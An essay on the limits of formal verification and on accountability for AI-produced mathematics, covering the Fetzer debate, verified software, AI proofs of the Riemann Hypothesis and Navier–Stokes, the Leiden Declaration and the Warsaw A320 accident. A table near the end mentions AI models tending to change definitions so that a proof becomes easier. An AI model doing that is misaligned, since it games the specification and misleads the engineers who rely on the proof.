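In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that people could in principle work out everything a program would do from its text, by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in 1988 in *Program verification*. He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is an abstract structure. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how physical processes behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, and that a completely reliable method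 of program verification is impossible even in theory.

Many computer scientists were furious about Fetzer's article. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. He replied that Hoare had promised one. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. If his critics wanted only relative verification, they did not disagree with his main premise.

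They did disagree about how much the lack of a guarantee matters. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) describes several replies to Fetzer. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the gap hardly matters. If Fetzer's objection ruled out useful proofs about computers, they said, it would rule out physics too. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that a proof excludes certain kinds of error and so gives evidence that a program will run correctly.

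Barwise, a logician, blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. Fetzer's point applies to all applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge will stand, but engineers still calculate loads because they have good evidence that their models fit. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people design the machines to behave like the models.

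Richard Dudley of MIT, one of Barwise's readers, pointed out that the quotation from Hoare omitted the words "in any given environment". Those words matter because Barwise thought the hardest part was modelling the surroundings and the users. A program can compute exactly what its designers wanted and still fail in a situation they didn't anticipate.

Fetzer also said little about specifications. A contributor to the discussion *Fetzer* on the System Safety mailing list observed that verification compares a program with a specification, so it is trivially possible if the specification contains no requirements. Every program meets such a specification, and the proof takes one step. It is more useful to ask whether the specification contains the right requirements.

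Fetzer was right that no proof, whether in Lean or on paper, can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. That gives engineers a reason to test their machines as well as use proofs, but not to do without proofs. Paulson (2025) makes the same point in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, where he says the argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing.

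### Verified software and its faults

Proofs about software used to be rare because they took so much work, and AI is reducing that work. By the Lean project's own account, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months. Microsoft is using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, and another project aims to verify the messaging app Signal. Both projects use a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust code into Lean, so users also have to trust the translation.

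The AI-written compression program lean-zip is a good test of what such proofs achieve. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data, as long as the data fits within a size limit. A program that left every file unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem. Lean-zip also passed the tests for the original software, which rules out this useless program.

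The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while a file from the internet could be damaged or malicious. It covers neither of the two faults that Gopinathan reported in April, the freeze and the memory error in Lean's runtime.

Other verified software has a similar record. Paulson reports that researchers found bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts. Gerwin Klein, whose team verified every function in the seL4 operating-system kernel, told Paulson that they still test code that the proofs assume to be correct, versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, and how long operations take. They also test the specification by checking that the kernel's interface does what they intended.

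Paulson concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code. This is encouraging but partly true by definition, because any fault that the specification doesn't cover counts as outside what was verified, even if it freezes a user's computer.

But testing can't replace proof either. After driving a car for an hour, a driver can guess how it will handle a steeper hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A proof covers all these inputs at once, while tests show whether the machine and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

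Kallel and El Louadi draw a similar lesson for cryptography from OpenAI's August result on the closest vector problem. Some encryption systems depend on problems like this one being hard to solve, and OpenAI's theorem is that this problem is hard in a technical sense. They want specialists to review the definition of "hard" before anyone relies on the theorem. Even if the definition is right, the theorem is about the hardest cases of the problem, while encryption needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

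### When missing understanding does harm

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients have a disease without revealing whether any particular person is one of them. A method called differential privacy adds random noise to the count. A theorem guarantees that the published figure is almost equally likely whether the true count is 10 or 11, but the theorem assumes that the noise can be any real number.

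A computer can produce only certain values. To exaggerate the effect, suppose that its noise is always a multiple of 0.3. If the hospital publishes 10.6, the true count could be 10, with noise of 0.6. It can't be 11, because the noise would have to be −0.4. Someone who already knew about the other ten patients now knows that the eleventh person doesn't have the disease. The gaps on real computers are far smaller, but Ilya Mironov showed that attackers could exploit them.

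Here the theorem is true and its hypothesis is very nearly true, but the guarantee still fails. The hospital has no warning, because the published figures look as random as they should. Someone who understood the proof would have had one, because the proof compares the chance that the noise is 0.6 with the chance that it is −0.4, which requires both values to be possible.

SampCert, a Lean-verified system that Amazon uses, avoids the problem by proving theorems about noise that takes only discrete values, which a computer can generate exactly. Its proofs use advanced mathematics, including Fourier analysis, but the hospital wouldn't need to understand any of that. Once the hypotheses match what the computer does, someone who understood the proofs would have far fewer errors to catch.

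Barwise thought that nearly true axioms usually lead to nearly true conclusions, provided the world is "continuous enough". The carpenter's brace is like this, since an error of one degree changes the length by less than 1 per cent. But suppose that an engineer calculates *x* and *y* from two measurements:

*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001

The solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. If the second instrument reads 2.0002 instead, the solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 2. A standard theorem guarantees exactly one solution each time, but the engineer cannot tell from it that a tiny measurement error has completely changed the answer.

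She may not need to understand a proof to find this out. An AI system could prove a further theorem in Lean showing that errors in the second measurement become 10,000 times larger in the answer. Checked theorems about error can therefore partly replace understanding. But somebody has to think to ask for them and know which hypotheses are likely to fail in practice. People who understand a proof can see where it uses each hypothesis, which is often how they know what to ask.

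Not understanding how an answer was found does little harm when users can check the answer. A commenter on Computational Complexity compared AI proofs to the Risch algorithm, which computers use to find integrals. The algorithm gives people no insight into the answer, but many of them just need the answer. If a program reports that the integral of *x*eˣ is (*x* − 1)eˣ, anyone who knows some calculus can confirm it without knowing how the program found it, by differentiating the result to get *x*eˣ back.

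### Fields without a checker

AI companies are applying similar models to medicine and materials science. Hindustan Times notes that software in these fields can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. No program can confirm from agreed rules that a proposed drug works.

Medicine hasn't always waited for explanations. Doctors had used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. They relied on experience, and for newer drugs they rely on trials that compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Like a proof checker, a trial can establish a result without anyone knowing why it holds.

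But a clinical trial makes far more mistakes than Lean. Suppose that an AI system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 10 work. A typical trial detects 80 per cent of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those that don't. It will pass 8 good drugs and about 50 useless ones, so about 86 per cent of the drugs that pass are useless. After a second trial of the same kind, about 28 per cent of the remaining drugs will still be useless. AI provers can make thousands of bad guesses because Lean almost never accepts one. Drug companies can't test guesses as freely, because trials pass too many useless drugs, cost far more than running Lean and expose patients to risk.

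An explanation helps before the trial by giving researchers a reason to test some drugs and not others. It also helps afterwards. Vane found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins. Some of these substances protect the stomach lining, so his discovery helped to explain why aspirin can damage the stomach.

In some fields, software can check only part of what needs checking. For example, it can test whether a bank's program follows a formal version of a regulation, but not whether that version matches what the regulators intended. Kallel and El Louadi warn against reporting a pass on the first question as if it also settled the second.

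Even an unexplained theorem has one advantage over an unexplained prediction, because its formal statement lists the conditions under which it holds. An engineer can ask whether her machine meets each condition. An AI system's prediction that a drug will help a patient may come with no such list. A trial shows how the drug affected its participants, but without an explanation, doctors have little basis for judging whether it will do the same for a patient who is much older or takes other medicines.

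## Who answers for a result that nobody understands

Accountability for a theorem means that somebody has to give reasons for the result, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences of the mistake. When a drug that nobody can explain harms a patient, the family may want similar things: an explanation, a warning that protects the next patient, and compensation.

In ordinary mathematics the author usually does all of this. When a referee questioned a step in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles was the obvious person to ask. He found that he couldn't justify it and spent about a year repairing the proof with Taylor's help. If they had failed, his reputation would have suffered most. These duties fell to one person because Wiles could not have written the proof without understanding it. Readers who saw his name on it knew whom to question, who could probably fix a mistake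 and whom to blame.

With Alpöge's proof, the duties fall to different people. A number theorist who doubts a line can run a checker. If she wants to know what the line is for, she may learn more from Rubinstein or Slijepčević, who have tried to explain the argument, than from Alpöge. If the proof turned out to exploit a fault in Lean, programmers would fix the fault, and someone with a capable AI system would have to look for a new proof. Alpöge and Anthropic would be embarrassed, but people who had relied on the theorem would also suffer losses.

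### Opaque models, proofs and companies

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person can't inspect or follow the steps that matter. The model that finds a proof, the proof itself and the company's way of working can all be opaque, and a formal check deals with each differently.

Nobody can trace how Claude came up with the idea of chaining theta lifts, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Leonhard Euler discovered in the 1730s that 4,294,967,297 is 641 × 6,700,417, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how he found 641. Similarly, a formal check removes the need to understand the model. But it can't show where an idea came from, so Lean would accept a proof even if the model had taken its main step from somebody's paper without credit.

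Anyone can open the files, but the proof is so long and disorderly that it is hard to follow. A check shows that the proof is valid but doesn't make it easier to understand.

A company's process is opaque because the people inside keep it private, and a formal check of a proof doesn't reveal it. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and he only partly explained why he published when he did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he mentioned "a constraint to respect" in his note and wrote that Anthropic's leaders agreed with him about what to do. The constraint was presumably the share sale. But he also called himself "clearly unilaterally responsible" for feeling that he couldn't wait any longer, as Freedom Bunker quotes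 him. Outsiders can't tell from this how much of the decision was his and how much was Anthropic's.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a more serious dispute. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one, which OpenAI denied. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI later credited both men with concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* comments that a company doesn't usually make such an offer within days if it considers an allegation baseless. But a company might also do so to end a damaging quarrel. Investigators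 would need emails, dates and the model's logs to settle this, because the Lean code would be equally valid whoever had the idea first.

### Should Alpöge have waited?

Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand, as Off the Kuff reports. The remark can be spelled out as an argument:

1. Someone who releases a proof vouches for it and must be able to answer questions about it.
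2. Nobody can answer questions about a proof without understanding it.
3. Alpöge didn't fully understand his proof.
4. So he should not have released it yet.

The second premise is true of some questions, but not of whether the proof is correct. This difference mattered when Shinichi Mochizuki claimed in 2012 to have proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the relationship between addition and multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), an interview with Granville, recalls that nearly all mathematicians found the 500-page argument impossible to follow. Two mathematicians later translated large parts of it into familiar terms and reported a gap that one of them called "serious" and "unfixable". Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand his work.

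By his own account, Mochizuki met Conrad's condition, but his answers did not settle whether the proof was right. Alpöge couldn't answer many questions about his proof, but outsiders certified it within a day. So an author's understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for other people to establish that a proof is correct.

The first premise depends on what Alpöge vouched for. He said that he believed he had a proof, that he hadn't mastered it, and that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. An astronomer can report a strange new object before she can explain it, as long as she doesn't pretend she can. Conrad's argument counts against anyone who presents such a proof as ordinary authorship, but it doesn't show that Alpöge should have kept his proof private. If he had, other people would have kept trying to prove something he already knew to be true.

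According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Granville told Nature that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing the result, and that "What he released is garbled". Omni's *AI-chefen*, a Swedish news summary, says Granville was describing the four-page note.

His argument is usually a good one, because an author can explain a proof once, while readers without an explanation each have to work it out. If an author spends 200 hours on an explanation that saves 100 readers 20 hours each, the net saving is 1,800 hours. But the calculation assumes that the author is the person best placed to explain the proof. Alpöge would first have had to learn large parts of the subject that specialists already knew.

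He had less excuse for the state of the code. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he accepted the criticism and said he should have cleaned the code up, but had run into unexpected difficulties. His colleagues at Anthropic then took five days to cut it to less than half a per cent of its original length. He had already waited four days before announcing the result, and waiting another week might have spared volunteers a lot of work on code that hardly anyone needed to read.

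Anthropic had been more careful in August, when Claude increased the share of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied Claude's work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier ones. Meanwhile, Claude worked with Eric Easley, also on Anthropic's staff, to produce the Lean version. The Riemann proof was a much bigger job, but the August release shows that the company could combine formal checking with review by its own experts.

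Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge in a blog post on 23 November. Hindustan Times reports that he borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library containing every possible book. In Calegari's telling, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. On this view, an author owes readers an understanding of the book, but someone who finds it only has to show it to them and describe it honestly.

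The image only partly fits Alpöge's account of his role, since he also says he chose the approach and guided Claude towards it. Nearly all the library's books are nonsense, and many look like proofs, so the finder has to give people a way to recognise the right one. Alpöge did this by publishing a formal proof. But only people with access to Anthropic's internal model could search this library. Someone who searches a private library owes other people some account of how he did it, and Alpöge has not released his prompts.

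Calegari and Conrad agree that understanding is the goal, and Calegari tells his students that mathematics is "not a race to be the first to prove something by button pressing". They disagree about whether publication has to wait for understanding. Calegari has the better case, because the formal proof was complete, anyone could test it, and Alpöge was open about what he didn't understand. Conrad's criticism would be fair if someone released a long prose proof with the same admission and no formal check, because the author couldn't defend it and no machine could verify it. Calegari also said, "Now the work on RH can begin," and Alpöge has promised to do some of that work by writing the argument out properly.

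### OpenAI's October release

Terence Tao noted that readers of the Riemann proof at least have a human author to consult. Finding someone to consult is harder for readers of the mathematics OpenAI released on 6 October, which its model produced in bulk.

Descriptions of the release give different totals because they count different things. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts, or about 22 per cent. The "hundreds of long-standing open problems" mentioned in Hindustan Times are a wider category of everything solved with AI since September. Counts of OpenAI's smaller August release differ for the same reason. OpenAI presented it as ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) counts twelve main theorems, and Kallel and El Louadi counted 38 formal theorem statements.

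The three October manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were all among the 560 without a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to find any other mistakes in those 560 by reading them. If each took a week, one specialist working 46 weeks a year would need about 12 years. In a June press release that Silicon Reckoner (2026) reproduces, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had warned that inaccurate AI-generated drafts are easy to produce and could fill the literature with false results, on which other people would then build.

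Alpöge made it easy to check whether his result was true, but left readers to work out why. OpenAI's manuscripts contained arguments in prose, however badly written, but for more than three-quarters of them, readers had to check the correctness themselves. A company that releases hundreds of papers could reasonably pay for more of the checking, since it decides how many to release. If other people have to find the mistakes, the company has less reason to hold back a doubtful manuscript.

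Public mistakes are embarrassing, which gives an AI company some reason to avoid them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an outsider, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions he had missed. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know a solution. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. The proofs may well have been valid, and Lean could not have caught the mistake because it doesn't check whether a result is new.

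### Rules for authors and journals

Mathematicians had already tried to write rules for such cases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. Sixteen people drafted it after a workshop in Leiden. The declaration had 37 verified signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, and later had more than 4,400.

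The drafters want authors who use AI to do the following:

- disclose the tools and computing resources they used;
- look for the earlier work that made a result possible, and state openly if they can't identify it;
- provide formal proofs where this is feasible and appropriate;
- take sole responsibility for the correctness of the paper and its citations.

The Declaration says that neither credit nor responsibility should go to an AI system. It recommends that journals and mathematical societies hold AI-assisted results to standards that fit the risks, for instance by requiring a human description of the central arguments, or formal verification where appropriate. They should also insist on publication in peer-reviewed outlets, because press releases and blog posts can't replace review. The Declaration also recommends that funders support research laboratories independent of industry, and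 consider its values before paying for collaborations with companies.

Many journals already had similar authorship rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Nature announced the same year that it would not credit a language model as an author.

These rules make clear who bears the consequences of a mistake, but human authors may still be unable to explain why a result is true. The Leiden Declaration makes them responsible for the "correctness and adequacy" of their arguments. Alpöge can take responsibility for correctness by using several checkers, auditing the axioms and comparing the formal statement with an agreed version, as the head of a laboratory does for an instrument she didn't build, but he can't judge the adequacy of arguments he hasn't mastered.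 It might be more useful to require authors to list which parts of a proof they can explain and which they accept only because a checker did. Alpöge partly did this in his note and its footnotes.

Making human authors solely responsible also leaves companies with little responsibility. A company can build the model, choose the problems and get the publicity, while its employees answer for the paper. The drafters ask collaborations with industry to meet the same standards as other mathematicians, but they can't enforce this, and a company that publishes on its own website doesn't need a journal's approval. Even supporters see the document as a beginning. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which Avigad directs, calls the recommendations "intentionally modest". The Association for Human Mathematics goes further by having its members promise not to work with commercial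 AI companies, whereas the Leiden drafters only want mathematicians to choose their tools carefully.

A reader of Silicon Reckoner objected that finding flaws and missing citations in AI-generated papers might be interesting work for mathematicians. It may be, but people enjoy such work less when hundreds of papers arrive at once and nobody pays them for it.

The Declaration also reflects the technology of May 2026, before the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs. No referee can read the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof, so a journal that received it would have to review its formal statement, the record of the checks and a human account of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules for its prize "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and according to International Business Times the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the money.

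### After an engineering failure

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The plane had thrust reversers, which slow it down by redirecting the engines' thrust. They are dangerous in flight, so the software allowed them only on the ground. It counted the plane as on the ground when each main leg of the landing gear carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilots expected a crosswind and landed with the plane tilted, so the left wheels touched down about nine seconds after the right. During that time the software blocked the reversers because it still counted the plane as in the air, although it was already rolling along the runway.

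Investigators blamed mainly the crew's decisions, but added that the plane's design had limited the use of its brakes. A proof assistant would not have caught the problem. With loads in kilograms, the definition could look like this in Lean:

```lean
def OnGround (left right : Nat) : Prop :=
  left ≥ 6300 ∧ right ≥ 6300
```

The symbol `∧` means "and". An AI prover could prove that the software allows the reversers when, and only when, `OnGround` holds. The theorem would be true of the program, but the reversers would still have stayed locked in Warsaw.

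Suppose that a manufacturer had relied on such a proof. The people involved would have different duties:

| Role | Before the result is in use | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the formal statement | Explain each definition in ordinary words and test it on awkward cases, such as a tilted landing | Explain why the definition missed the case, and correct it |
| Ran the check | Record the exact statement, the axioms and the version of each checker | Rerun the check and report whether the proof is still valid |
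| Built the AI model | Disclose known faults, such as a tendency to change definitions to make a proof easier | Give investigators the logs and warn other users |
| Applied the result | Confirm that the theorem's conditions hold in service, and test the machine | Stop using it and compensate the people harmed |

In this example, most of the blame would belong to whoever wrote `OnGround` and to the manufacturer that used it. The people who ran the check would be to blame only if they had also vouched for the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so they would have to answer for a mistake in either. The company that built the model would not be at fault if the model validly proved the theorem it was given.

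That changes if the model also wrote the definition, as AI systems do in Tau Ceti. An engineer would then have to review the definition and adopt it as her own, because otherwise nobody who could answer for it would have approved it. OpenAI honestly labelled its August results "agent-reviewed", but the label doesn't identify a person who accepts that duty. The same release sets a good example for the people who run checks. According to noze, one file gives the Lean name, location and axioms of each main theorem, so a reader can find the twelve statements without searching 249 pages.

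When duties are divided, each party may blame another. Injured passengers can't be expected to work out whether a fault came from a definition, a checker or a model. One party should therefore answer to them for the whole system, and the manufacturer is the natural choice because it selects the tools, can test the plane and can buy insurance. It could then try to recover the compensation from a supplier, but probably not from Lean's developers, who give the software away under a licence that disclaims liability.

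Investigators could explain this failure without understanding the AI's proof. They would need to know why somebody chose 6.3 tonnes on both legs and whether anyone had considered a tilted landing. Those questions are about planes, so an engineer could answer them even if the proof had a million lines.

### Depending on a few companies

Outsiders have less power to hold a company to account when it controls the only model that can produce a result. The Leiden drafters write that understanding a mathematical argument should in principle require "no proprietary knowledge or equipment". In September The Next Web concluded that only organisations that can spend as much as OpenAI would be able to reproduce results like its Navier–Stokes proof. If so, other researchers can't repeat the search, vary it or find out how often it fails.

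Anyone can check a public proof. Rubinstein repeated the checks on the Riemann proof and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. He didn't need access to the model that produced it. People could still check the proof if Anthropic retired that model or went out of business, because others have copies of the files.

This is a good reply to doubts about whether a published theorem is true, but it covers only what companies choose to publish. Suppose a company's model tries 1,000 open problems and solves 50, and the company publishes those 50 proofs. Outsiders can confirm every one without learning that the success rate was 5 per cent, which they would need to know before trusting the model with something Lean can't check. A company could also keep an important theorem to itself. If its model found a fast way to factor the large numbers that protect encrypted messages, other people would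 have no proof to check and no warning that their messages were unsafe.

Companies can also publish their methods long after their results. The Next Web notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

The Leiden drafters want governments to pay for public computing infrastructure to give academics an alternative to the companies' systems. Competing with the largest models would be expensive. Checking proofs is much cheaper, since nanoda needed only about half an hour for the whole Riemann proof. But a university that wants to know how many attempts failed before a proof succeeded would still have to ask the company for its records.
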